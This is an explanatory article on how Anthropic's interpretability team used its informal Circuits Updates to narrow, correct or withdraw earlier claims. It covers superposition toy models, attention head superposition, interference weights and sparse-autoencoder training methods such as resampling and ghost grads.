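# How Anthropic's Circuits Updates revised its earlier interpretability claims

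## The Transformer Circuits Thread, its update notes and the claims they revise

The Transformer Circuits Thread is the website where the interpretability team at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, publishes its research. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a trained neural network computes by examining its internal numbers. The team has published long articles there since 2021. In May 2023 it added a series of short, informal notes called Circuits Updates, and in some of them it retracts, limits or re-explains claims from the articles. Other researchers have built on the articles, so it matters which claims the team still holds.

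### History and formats

The Thread continues the Circuits thread, a series of articles analyzing vision networks neuron by neuron that the online journal Distill began in March 2020. That series is the oldest entry in the Thread's feed, as relayed by RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread* page, and the team notes there that its work on transformers (the networks behind today's language models) builds heavily on it. The Thread's own first posts were recorded talks and a set of exercises, dated December 17, 2021. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a long article that reverse-engineered small toy models, followed on December 22.

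Long articles on the Thread look much like journal papers, with author lists, contribution statements and appendices. Some also include comments from outsiders. For *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) invited several external researchers to respond and printed their replications below the text, a practice adopted from Distill. The team also publishes notes on single subjects, which fall between the articles and the updates. It labels these notes "preliminary" or "informal"; *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) is labeled "informal".

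The updates began as collections. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) contains eight short research notes, each with its own authors, followed by a digest of new comments on older articles and a long review of work by other groups. Recent issues are shorter. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of June 2026 has one item, on a way to summarise a whole turn of conversation at once. The October 2026 issue also has one, a summary of a longer post on the forum LessWrong. Both items come from the company's fellowship programme.

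Every issue from 2023 to 2026 opens with a nearly identical disclaimer. The team says that some notes are early work on which it expects to publish more, and that others are minor points that will probably never become a paper. It asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague sharing thoughts "for a few minutes at a lab meeting, rather than a mature paper". The informal note may therefore be the only record of a minor point.

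### Chronology of the updates

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of September 2025 calls the series "monthly", but it has rarely come out every month. There have been twenty issues: two in 2023 (May and July), eight in 2024 (every month from January to September except May), seven in 2025 (January, April, and each month from July to November) and three in 2026 (May, June and October). October's appears to be the only issue between July and early December 2026.

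Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* had two gaps of about six months each. The first ran from July 18, 2023 to the January 2024 update, and the second from the November 2025 update to the May 2026 update, which came out on June 1. The team kept publishing articles during both gaps. One of its best-known articles, on sparse autoencoders, appeared in October 2023, and articles on emotion concepts and on translating a model's internal activity into plain language appeared in spring 2026.

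The team also publishes some of its revisions outside the monthly Circuits Updates. The January 2024 update included a note on the team's priorities, but when they shifted again, Lindsey (2026) announced the change in a separate post on December 3, *Interpretability team priorities update*. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), also published separately, in August, took up a question from the first update.

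### Neurons, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer of a transformer reads this vector and adds its own output to it. The running total is called the residual stream.

Some layers, called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, consist of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The usual textbook choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the product to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

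In most vector spaces, no direction is more natural than another. Neurons are worth studying in particular because a ReLU acts on each one separately, which singles out their directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis of such directions a "privileged basis" and uses the word "neuron" only for directions in one. In theory the residual stream has no privileged basis, but Anthropic's team reported in March 2023 that in practice its coordinates are not all alike.

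Many neurons respond to more than one thing. In the vision network Inception v1, a single neuron fires for cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and they call neurons that fire for a single thing monosemantic.

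The "things" are features. A feature is roughly a property of the input or output that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. Nobody has a satisfying exact definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. The first was any function of the input, but that would include mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second was any property that people can understand, but that would exclude properties a network might discover before people understand them. The third was any property for which a sufficiently large network would reliably set aside a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind and admitted that it was slightly circular. Eight months later, in the first update, Anthropic's researchers conceded that they did not really know what a feature was.

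The team's main explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons (or, more generally, dimensions) by letting the features' directions overlap a little. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others seem slightly active too.

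A small case shows how this can work. Take three features and only two dimensions, and let the three directions point 120 degrees apart:

- feature 1: (1, 0)
- feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only feature 1 is present, with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). We read off each feature by multiplying this vector by the feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. The readings are 2, −1 and −1. The two false readings are interference, and because they are negative, a ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct strength for every feature.

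If features 1 and 2 are both present, each with strength 2, the vector becomes (1, 1.73) and the readings are 1, 1 and −2. After the ReLU, both features come out at half their true strength. The packing therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together. This is why the hypothesis depends on sparsity, meaning that nearly all features must be absent on any given input.

### The sparse autoencoder

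To try to unpack features that a network has packed this way, researchers can use dictionary learning, which mathematicians have long studied. It explains data as sums of a few directions from a large learned collection. A simple form of it is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train on the activations of the model they want to understand.

Its first half, the encoder, takes an activation vector *x* and computes a strength *f* for each feature in the dictionary, again with a ReLU, so that no strength is negative. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild *x* from those strengths:

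x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here *b* is a constant vector and each *d* is the direction of one feature, with length 1. Training adjusts both halves to make the following loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sum of the feature strengths times a weight λ, which the researcher chooses. The goal is to keep the number of active features low, but training works by small adjustments and a count does not respond to them, so the sum stands in for it. If the directions did not have a fixed length, the autoencoder could halve every strength, double every direction, and lower the penalty without becoming any sparser.

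The three features from above show what the penalty does. The activation vector is again (2, 0), *b* is zero and λ is 0.1. The strengths (2, 0, 0) rebuild the vector exactly. So do the strengths (3, 1, 1), because the three directions add up to zero, so adding one unit of each changes nothing. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so the loss comes only from the penalty. It is 0.2 for (2, 0, 0) and 0.5 for (3, 1, 1), so training favours the answer with a single active feature.

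As a side effect, the basic loss rewards the autoencoder for understating how strongly features are present. Lowering the one active strength from 2 to 1.95 raises the reconstruction error to 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.195. The total is 0.1975, slightly lower than the total for the true answer.

The loss also doesn't measure how the model uses its activations afterwards. Bricken and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because they could use each feature's effect on the output as an independent check. But it also means that a low loss doesn't prove that the model computes with these features. They chose an SAE partly because of this concern. They feared that more powerful forms of dictionary learning might recover features that the model can't access, whereas an SAE is built much like an MLP layer and should be about as capable as one. An SAE can also handle very large datasets.

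### The four articles and their hedges

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only as many features as they had dimensions when features were common, but more when features were rare. The paper lists four results as demonstrated: superposition is real, an abrupt "phase change" determines whether a feature goes into superposition, some computation is possible in superposition, and the features arrange themselves into regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons. Elhage and colleagues then hypothesized that the networks people actually use "are in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks", but cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". On the current web page, they also say that sparse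 structure in superposition is the "ground truth" of the toy model and not just a useful interpretation of it, a sentence missing from the version posted in September 2022.

In January 2023 Henighan and colleagues trained the same kind of toy model on limited data. Their inputs had 10,000 features, each absent 99.9 percent of the time, and in the main experiments the model had two dimensions to store them in. The model memorised small training sets, representing the examples as a regular polygon, and generalised from large ones, representing five of the features as a pentagon. In between, the results were "messier and harder to interpret", and the error on new data rose before it fell, a pattern called double descent. The team called the work "very preliminary" and expected its theory of memorisation to be too simple, but was firm that double descent is not an artefact of having only two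 dimensions or of difficulties with optimisation. Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, replicated the overall pattern in a comment on the page, but his errors in the middle range reached 5,000, against about 1.01 in the article. Neither he nor the team could explain the difference.

*Towards Monosemanticity*, from October 2023, moved from toy models to a real but tiny language model, a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion of its activation vectors, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. Their most important claim was that dictionary learning finds features "significantly more monosemantic than neurons". One feature, for example, responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training data but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. The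 team had chosen features for detailed study because they were easy to analyse, had found no satisfactory single measure of success, and granted that results from one layer might not carry over to deeper models. It took "an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact, though it added that similar features in separately trained models suggested that features exist in some sense beyond a single model.

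The team posted *Scaling Monosemanticity* on the Thread in May 2024 and again as a preprint in May 2026. It applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, using SAEs with up to 34 million features trained on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. The features worked across languages and for images, though the SAEs had been trained only on text, and researchers could use them to steer the model's behaviour. Some features related to deception, bias or dangerous content, but the team warned against reading much into their existence, since a model may represent lying without telling lies. In the preprint's abstract, Templeton and colleagues (2026) name two broader limits. The set of features is incomplete, and there are no rigorous methods for checking whether the features "faithfully capture model computations". The second limit is serious because the features were meant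 to capture those computations.

### Kinds of revision

A partial walk-back is a later statement by the same team that withdraws or weakens part of an earlier claim and leaves the rest standing. Not every change of view is one. It helps to separate five kinds of revision:

- A correction fixes an error, such as a bug in the code or a wrong number.
- A reversal withdraws advice. The team once recommended a procedure and now recommends against it.
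- A narrowing keeps a claim but limits it to fewer conditions. The first update contains an early case, a note that the neat shapes in the toy models depend on how many features compete for space and on how long training lasts.
- A reinterpretation keeps a result and explains it differently. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on a sister site of the Thread, accept that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, but find that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts to the output at once.
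- A supersession replaces a method without finding it wrong.

Anyone who relied on a number that the team has since corrected must redo the work. Results from a superseded method are still as good as they were, although a newer method would give better ones.

Real cases are hard to sort into these kinds, mainly because the original claims were hedged. Suppose a later note reported that large language models show none of the regular shapes from the toy models. That would contradict nothing in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022), which said it was very unclear what would generalise. Many readers would still say it narrowed the paper's claim, because it would contradict what they took the paper to mean. An agnostic position is even harder to revise, because evidence on either side is compatible with it.

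The opposite mistake is to treat a general hedge as covering every claim in a paper. Henighan and colleagues called their study very preliminary, but they stated without qualification that difficulties with optimisation were not the cause of double descent. If that claim turned out to be wrong, changing it would still be a correction, even though they had called the study preliminary.

The disclaimer in the Circuits Updates also covers their revisions of earlier claims. When an update weakens a claim from a long article, the revision is as informal as a comment in a lab meeting, while the original claim comes from a finished paper. The team may also change its mind about the revision. The fairest test is probably to compare the old and new claims, each with its own conditions, and ask whether both could be true.

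## Revisions to the toy models of superposition

Toy models are the clearest test of the superposition hypothesis because researchers choose the features and therefore know the correct answer. Anthropic's team has still revised several of its toy-model results, once within two months. The revisions concern the shapes that features form, a training regime that nobody could explain, and the extension of superposition from features to attention heads and weights.

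### Feature geometry

The main 2022 experiment on the regular shapes had 400 features and 30 dimensions, and the researchers measured what share of a dimension each feature had to itself. If Wᵢ is the vector that the model learns for feature *i*, and Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, that share is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / [(Ŵᵢ·W₁)² + (Ŵᵢ·W₂)² + (Ŵᵢ·W₃)² + …]

Each of the three directions in the earlier triangle has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others, so D = 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. The corners of a pentagon get 2/5 each, those of a tetrahedron 3/4, and two opposite vectors 1/2. As the team varied the sparsity, the features clustered at fractions like these, with gaps between them. The researchers suspected that such a neat pattern was partly specific to their setup, but they also wrote that the number of features made no difference as long as it was much larger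 than the number of dimensions.

Tom Henighan and Chris Olah qualified this in Anthropic's May 2023 update. They reported that the clean shapes depend on "feature pressure", the ratio of the number of features the model would ideally represent to the number of dimensions it has. In some regimes, they got clean geometry only after they added features or trained for longer. They didn't say where those regimes lie, so it is hard to tell whether the 2022 proviso, "much larger", already excluded them. If it did, both statements are true, and the revision narrows the earlier claim.

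Oddly, the model ends up not representing the additional features that make the shapes cleaner. Henighan and Olah guessed that the leftover features may remain as tiny vectors that add noise, or that the model may be using these "epsilon features" in superposition, but they left the question open.

Sparsity also affects the geometry. In July 2025 Olah and colleagues trained similar toy models until they stopped improving. When each feature was present a quarter of the time, the angles of a pentagon appeared. At 0.1 percent there was no clean geometry, although the interference between features never exceeded a certain limit. Rarity alone can't explain the lack of clean geometry, because Henighan and colleagues had found a neat pentagon at the same 0.1 percent, with 10,000 features in two dimensions, a pressure of 5,000 features per dimension. They had also rescaled every input to the same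 length, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that pressure helps produce clean geometry. These findings don't change the more basic result that sparse features share dimensions.

### The unexplained middle regime

In Henighan and colleagues' study of memorisation, the model memorised datasets of up to about 1,000 samples and generalised above about 10,000, but nobody could work out what it was doing in between. This worried the team because the model's behaviour in that range might have been a counterexample to the idea that networks store linear features (features that correspond to directions) in superposition.

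In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Olah, Henighan and Adam Jermyn, who had since joined the team, reported that the regime was an artefact of failed optimisation. Training adjusts a network in small steps and can get stuck in a poor solution, especially when there are only two dimensions to move in. They trained models at a variety of learning rates (the size of the steps) and compared the training losses. The memorising solution had the lowest loss up to about 500,000 samples, 50 times the old upper threshold, and the generalising solution had the lowest loss beyond that. The lowest achievable loss therefore has a kink where the two solutions' loss curves cross, which physicists would call a first-order phase transition.

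What the model memorises also changes as the dataset grows to 500,000 samples. Features in the original setup are so rare that only about 1% of sample pairs share one. In a small dataset, most samples therefore share features with few or no others, and the model can store each one separately. In a dataset of 500,000, each sample shares a feature with about 5,000 others, so the model can no longer memorise samples exactly and instead stores clusters of related ones.

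An older observation supports the new account. In a comment on the January article, Jermyn described models that briefly learned general features and then forgot them by the end of training. His example had 10,000 samples. This is what one would expect if memorising gives the lower training loss at that size.

The new threshold also weakens a rule of thumb from the same comments. Jermyn had found that models generalise once each feature has appeared roughly ten times in the training data, or about 10,000 samples for these inputs. At 500,000 samples, each feature has appeared about 500 times. The figure of ten may still predict when ordinary training produces a model that generalises, but it doesn't mark the point at which generalising becomes the better solution.

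The implications for double descent are less clear. Henighan and colleagues had evidence for denying that poor optimisation caused it, since the bump in the error on new data also appeared in models with more than two dimensions, which trained more reliably. The July note discusses training loss but gives no errors on new data. Both claims can be true if double descent is real but the two-dimensional experiments put it at the wrong dataset size. Poor optimisation might also explain the far larger errors in Jermyn's replication, though nobody has shown this.

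The team concluded that the model "can be fully understood as linear features in superposition". "Fully" seems too strong. The new experiments show that better solutions exist and make sense, but they don't explain what the messy models produced by the original training procedure were doing. The team argues that such failures should be much rarer in realistic networks, which have far more dimensions.

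The findings about the two outer regimes still held after the revision. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Paper: Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* had already called these regimes the important finding and double descent only "the cherry on the cake".

### Attention head superposition

Besides MLP layers, a transformer has attention layers, which move information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads. For every token, a head distributes its attention over that token and the earlier ones, then copies information from the tokens it attends to. The head's QK circuit determines where it attends, and its OV circuit determines what it copies.

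In the May 2023 update Jermyn, Olah and Henighan proposed that heads, like neurons, can hold more than their number suggests. They trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens with certain patterns added. The patterns were skip-trigrams: if token A has occurred anywhere earlier and the current token is B, the next token is C. The researchers chose sets of them that seemed impossible for one head, such as

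- 0 … 1 → 4
- 0 … 2 → 5

An attention head that attends back to token 0 copies the same information whether the current token is 1 or 2, so it can't predict 4 in one case and 5 in the other. When there were more patterns that depended on both tokens than there were heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. The researchers called this attention head superposition and warned against studying heads in isolation.

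In July, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah worked out how the models solved the task by studying a simpler model with two heads. Two heads can handle a large number of these patterns without error. Head 0 always attends to the current token and predicts as if token 0 had occurred. If token 0 has occurred, head 1 attends to it and adds nothing. Otherwise, head 1 attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what head 0 added.

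Suppose there are six possible tokens, 0 to 5, and each head can raise or lower their scores. The model turns the final scores into probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Let head 0 add 8 points.

| Earlier tokens | Current token | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3 | 1 | +8 for token 4 | nothing | +8 for token 4 | token 4, 99.8% |
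| 3, 3 | 1 | +8 for token 4 | −8 for token 4 | 0 | every token, 16.7% |
| 0, 3 | 2 | +8 for token 5 | nothing | +8 for token 5 | token 5, 99.8% |
| 3, 3 | 2 | +8 for token 5 | −8 for token 5 | 0 | every token, 16.7% |

In every row, what a head writes depends only on the token it attends to, so neither head does anything that had seemed impossible. Adding another pattern, such as 0 … 3 → 2, requires one more entry in each head but no third head. Since two heads are enough, there is less reason to speak of superposition. Trained models are less tidy than the table, because both heads handle a share of the patterns and swap roles. Even so, the team wrote that it was no longer certain the label fitted, at least in the strict sense of features as directions.

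The warning about single heads is better supported than the label. Anyone who looked only at head 0 would conclude that the model predicts 4 after every 1.

Other researchers looked for a cleaner example of attention head superposition. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a two-head model that solves its task with perfect accuracy even though the answer depends on several earlier tokens. The post attributes this to nested if–else rules, so what a head copies from one token depends on tokens it is not attending to.

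The team published its own second attempt in Anthropic's January 2024 update. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly began with five "true" heads, each with a random attention pattern and random OV weights, and computed their effect on a residual stream of random numbers. They then trained a model with only two heads to reproduce the result. The model learned a single table of mixing weights, which it used to combine both the five attention patterns and the five sets of OV weights into two. Plotted as five points in two dimensions, the mixing weights strongly resembled the 2022 geometry. This happened only when the OV weights were sparse, much as ordinary superposition needs sparse features.

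This design avoids the flaw of the skip-trigram model because the researchers know that there are five things to store in two places. But it is artificial in another way, since the model receives the five correct attention patterns as input and only has to mix them, whereas a real head must compute its own pattern. The mixture can also have negative weights, while a standard head's attention is never negative. So the experiment shows that heads could be in superposition if networks could mix patterns this freely, but it doesn't show that networks do so.

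In April 2025, *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, added evidence from an actual language model, an 18-layer transformer. They studied it with a sparse network that learns features together with the way attention moves them from token to token. Each of the network's 100,000 features could use its own mixture of the layer's heads. When the researchers tied each feature to a single head, the network usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. The features also looked worse and more often connected unrelated tokens.

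Jermyn and colleagues call the evidence for attention superposition "significant" in their introduction, but only a "moderate update" where they describe this comparison. The more cautious wording seems right. Tying features to one head restricts the model, which would probably worsen the result even in a network without superposition. A factor of two to four is large, but the researchers had no such network to compare it with. Their method also mixes heads exactly as the January 2024 toy model does. They count this in favour of the hypothesis, but it also means the method can hardly find a different arrangement.

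They also found that attention features may span several layers. A sparse autoencoder trained on layers 4 and 10 together needed roughly half as many active features as two separate ones. None of this explained why a head attends where it does, which Jermyn and colleagues considered the main remaining problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) addressed it in July with a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features.

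### Weight superposition and interference weights

A network's weights are the fixed numbers that connect one layer to the next. In the May 2023 update, Olah pointed out that if the features of two layers are in superposition, the weights between them must be as well. The triangle of features again shows why. Suppose a layer only has to pass three features on unchanged. Ideally each feature would connect to its own copy with weight 1 and to the others with weight 0. But the features have to go through two dimensions, in directions 120 degrees apart, and the effective connections are the products of those directions:

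| | to feature 1 | to feature 2 | to feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from feature 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| from feature 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| from feature 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The team calls such effective connections virtual weights, because no single number in the network corresponds to them. The values of −0.5 are interference weights, which have no purpose and exist only because the features share space. A researcher who treated every value in the table as meaningful would wrongly conclude that feature 1 suppresses feature 2.

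Olah also proposed a formula for how a network compresses its ideal weights into the smaller space. In the formula, each ideal weight contributes a piece, and the real weights are the sum of the pieces. In July 2025 he withdrew the formula as a general rule. In Olah and colleagues' counterexample, a network must double two features but has only one dimension for them. It stores them in opposite directions, +1 and −1, so a single weight of 2 doubles both. The formula instead gives 2 × 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) × (−1) = 4. Olah and colleagues now suspect that in some cases the real weight is closer to the largest of the pieces than to their sum. This matters in practice because compressed sensing, the standard mathematics for recovering sparse data from a compressed version, assumes sums.

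Interference weights hinder what the team calls global analysis, a description of how the network works on every input. The team avoided these weights by studying one prompt at a time. In its circuit-tracing article of March 2025, it reported that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused over millions of tokens because the two features they connected were never active together. It suggested that these were interference weights. Turner and colleagues admitted in August 2026 that the team had suggested this "without further evidence".

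The July 2025 toy model provided some evidence, though only of what is possible. Olah and colleagues took the 2022 setup, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and studied the virtual weights between features instead of the features themselves. They defined interference in two ways. One compares each virtual weight with its ideal value. The other deletes the weight and checks whether the loss rises, which would mean the weight was useful. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the useful weights matched across the copies but the interference weights were unrelated. The team had seen the same pattern in 2023, when it compared two real one-layer language models.

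The researchers adjusted the toy model to produce the resemblance, which weakens it as evidence. They stopped training early because that matched the real models better. In real models, useful weights and interference weights overlap in size, so one can't simply discard the small ones. To reproduce this overlap, the team needed a more elaborate toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, and the match disappeared when the model was fully trained. Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat all their claims with "low confidence".

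Turner and colleagues then turned to a trained language model small enough to examine almost completely. It has one layer and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts the layer's output from its input, and wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and predictions. There were about 331 million. They scored them by two measures:

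- A weight's effectiveness is how much the model's predictions change without it.
- Its helpfulness is how much worse the predictions become without it. A weight with negative helpfulness does harm.

The main example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE. After the token "IN", the model should predict "E". The largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the predictions favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse. Its effect is only about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweigh it. When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" fell from the top and "E" rose to second place.

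The example connects one token directly to another, so it doesn't depend on a transcoder or autoencoder having found the right features, and it is convincing even to someone who doubts that such features are real. But it leaves open where the weight came from. Turner and colleagues argue, plausibly, that there would be no reason for the weight to be large if training could set each virtual weight separately. However, the model was trained on only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so a longer run might have shrunk some of the harmful weights.

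Across the whole model, a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, and many weights are useless. Deleting the least effective 70 percent of weights raised the loss from 3.38 by about 0.01, and deleting 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The vast majority of the most effective weights are helpful, and within each type of connection, the most effective helpful weight has at least ten times the effect of any harmful one.

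The team had hoped that removing interference would leave a network sparse enough to read, but the results were discouraging. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent helped on average, though many of their effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Even a strict count leaves tens of millions of helpful weights, several times the number of parameters in the original model. About 2.4 percent of the weights might be enough to keep 90 percent of the total benefit, but that estimate ignores the combined effect of removing many weights at once. When the researchers kept only 1 percent of the weights, the model performed much worse. They doubt that a better ranking of the weights would help much and think the solution is to find better units than the current features.

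The 2023 idea now has a measured example, but the formula that came with it no longer applies in general. The suggestion about Claude 3.5 Haiku remains unconfirmed. Turner and colleagues count any irrelevant or harmful virtual weight as interference, so Haiku's unused weights may qualify by definition. That would not show whether superposition produced them, and the tests that could help answer that question take too much compute to run on a model of that size.

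### Caloric theory and the use of wrong theories

These revisions all keep the superposition hypothesis. In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Henighan considered what would follow if the hypothesis were false, which he thought quite possible. He compared it to caloric theory, which held that heat is a massless fluid whose parts repel each other. Caloric theory was wrong, but it explained most of the measurements of its time. Sadi Carnot used it in 1824 to work out the ideal cycle of a heat engine, and it also led to a correction of Newton's figure for the speed of sound. Henighan concluded that working with superposition is "not a fool's errand", because the hypothesis may be correct enough to yield results that remain valid even if it is later rejected.

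The history supports him, but only for results that people could restate without the caloric theory. Later physicists could rebuild Carnot's limit on the efficiency of engines without caloric, though they had to give up his assumption that as much heat leaves an engine as enters it, because some of the heat becomes work. Similarly, Newton's figure for the speed of sound was about 15 percent too low because he overlooked that air warms when a sound wave compresses it. Supporters of caloric thought that compression squeezed the fluid out of the air, but the correction needs only the warming.

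By that standard, several of the toy-model findings would hold even if the superposition hypothesis were wrong. The two-head algorithm works whatever it is called. Deleting the weight from "IN" to "utions" improves the predictions whether or not superposition caused that weight, and the crossing at 500,000 samples is observed in the training losses. The claim that the memorisation model consists entirely of linear features in superposition would be wrong if the hypothesis were. The polygons would still occur in small networks, but they would no longer be much evidence about large ones.

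One weakness of Henighan's argument is that it works equally well for any theory. He chose a wrong theory that led to progress, but many wrong theories produced nothing useful. The example also doesn't help anyone decide in advance how much effort a doubtful theory deserves. He partly answers this objection by saying that a central challenge will be to design experiments that could prove the theories wrong.

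The team has tried to test the superposition hypothesis. It treated the middle regime as a possible counterexample, and in January 2024 it invited outsiders to build a realistic toy model that demonstrably stores information without superposition. It has also pointed to a successful test of a related hypothesis, that features are linear. This hypothesis implied that a network trained to play the board game Othello should represent the board with directions. Early experiments seemed to show that it did not, but Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, then found the directions. His result supports linear features, which superposition presupposes, but a network can have linear features without having more features than dimensions. A more direct challenge to superposition came in 2026, when researchers argued that the field had misdiagnosed polysemantic neurons as a sign of it.

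## Revisions to the training method for sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's team changed its advice on training sparse autoencoders several times between October 2023 and October 2025, and once withdrew a method two months after recommending it. Most of the changes address features that stop working during training or come out weaker than they should. The team mostly judged its fixes by whether they lowered the training loss, but a lower loss doesn't guarantee better features.

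### Dead features and resampling

Before the ReLU, a feature's value in an SAE is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias. If that value is below zero, the feature's strength is zero, and a small training adjustment would usually leave it there, so that input provides no signal for training the feature. A feature that stays below zero on every input is dead. The sparsity penalty makes this more likely because it pushes a feature's strength down each time the feature fires. Dead features waste computing power, since the SAE still calculates them.

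In its October 2023 article on a one-layer model, the team used neuron resampling to reset dead features, which it defined as those that had not fired in the last 12,500 training steps. Four times during training, the team measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs and picked one input for each dead feature, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss. The chosen input, scaled to length 1, became the feature's new direction. The team also gave the feature small encoder weights so that it would fire only weakly at first and not disturb the others.

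Resampling dead features worked better than leaving them alone or restarting them with random weights. But it caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down if the team resampled too often. The team expected someone to find a better method, so replacing resampling later did not contradict the article.

### Ghost grads

In Anthropic's January 2024 update, Adam Jermyn and Adly Templeton proposed a replacement called ghost grads, which they said worked "significantly better". "Grads" is short for gradients, the slopes used in training to decide which way to move each weight. The method adds a term to the loss that gives dead features a gradient at every step, instead of restarting them a few times. A feature counts as dead once it has gone 2 million tokens without firing.

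Suppose the real activation vector is (2, 1) and the live features rebuild it as (2, 0). There is one dead feature, with direction (0.6, 0.8), and its value before the ReLU is −3. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute the reconstruction error as usual. The missing part is (0, 1), so the squared error is 1.
2. Run the dead feature on its own, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. Its strength is now e⁻³, or about 0.05, instead of 0, and its output is (0.03, 0.04).
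3. Scale this output to half the length of the missing part. That means multiplying by about 10, which gives (0.3, 0.4).
4. Measure the squared distance between the scaled output and the missing part. It is 0.3² + 0.6² = 0.45.
5. Multiply this number by about 2.2 to make it equal to the ordinary error of 1.
6. Add the result to the loss.

Training treats the two multipliers, 10 and 2.2, as constants. The new term always equals the ordinary error, so only its slope is useful. With the multipliers fixed, raising the feature's value from −3 to −2.9 lowers the term from 1 to about 0.94. Training therefore raises the value, which brings the feature closer to firing. It also turns the feature's direction towards (0, 1), the part that the live features miss.

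When there is only one dead feature, the method raises its value only if the feature points within 60 degrees of the missing part. In the example, the angle is 37 degrees. A feature at a wider angle has to turn first, which is sensible, since reviving it in its current direction would do little good.

Jermyn and Templeton reported that ghost grads left very few dead features, often none, and performed at least as well as resampling for the same number of live features. Ghost grads roughly doubled the compute required. They argued that this was often worthwhile, because more than half the features in a very large autoencoder could die even with resampling. An autoencoder half that size with ghost grads would use about the same compute and have at least as many live features.

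A month later, Tom Conerly reported in Anthropic's February 2024 update that a bug in the team's code had marked every feature as dead for the first part of training, so ghost grads had acted on all of them. Training loss was worse without the bug. Conerly added that ghost grads had been a big improvement on one-layer models but had made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones, and that the team didn't understand well why or when they worked. This narrowed the January claim considerably. Anyone who had followed the January description had probably implemented a different and slightly worse method than the one the team had tested.

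In Anthropic's March 2024 update, the team withdrew the recommendation. It no longer saw meaningful gains from several changes it had suggested, including ghost grads, Beta1, and pruning. The two older pages now carry notices about this. Beta1 is a setting in Adam, the standard training algorithm, that controls how much each step relies on the gradients of earlier steps. Pruning usually means deleting parts of a network.

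The team described its earlier recommended changes as "superseded" and maintained that they had been real improvements to the training process of the time. But the newer process also included bug fixes, which the team didn't specify. Some of the old recommendations may have worked only because they compensated for bugs, in which case they were never good general advice. For outside users, the March note was in effect a reversal, because the team said the advice no longer helped it but didn't publish the new process until the following month.

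### Google DeepMind's replication

Google DeepMind's *[Full Post] Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, published on April 19, 2024, includes Senthooran Rajamanoharan's independent test of ghost grads. The test compares methods by L0, the average number of features active on a token, and by "loss recovered", the share of the language model's performance that remains when the SAE's reconstructions replace the real activations. For deeper models, Rajamanoharan used the change in the model's loss instead of loss recovered. The language models ranged from a one-layer model to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

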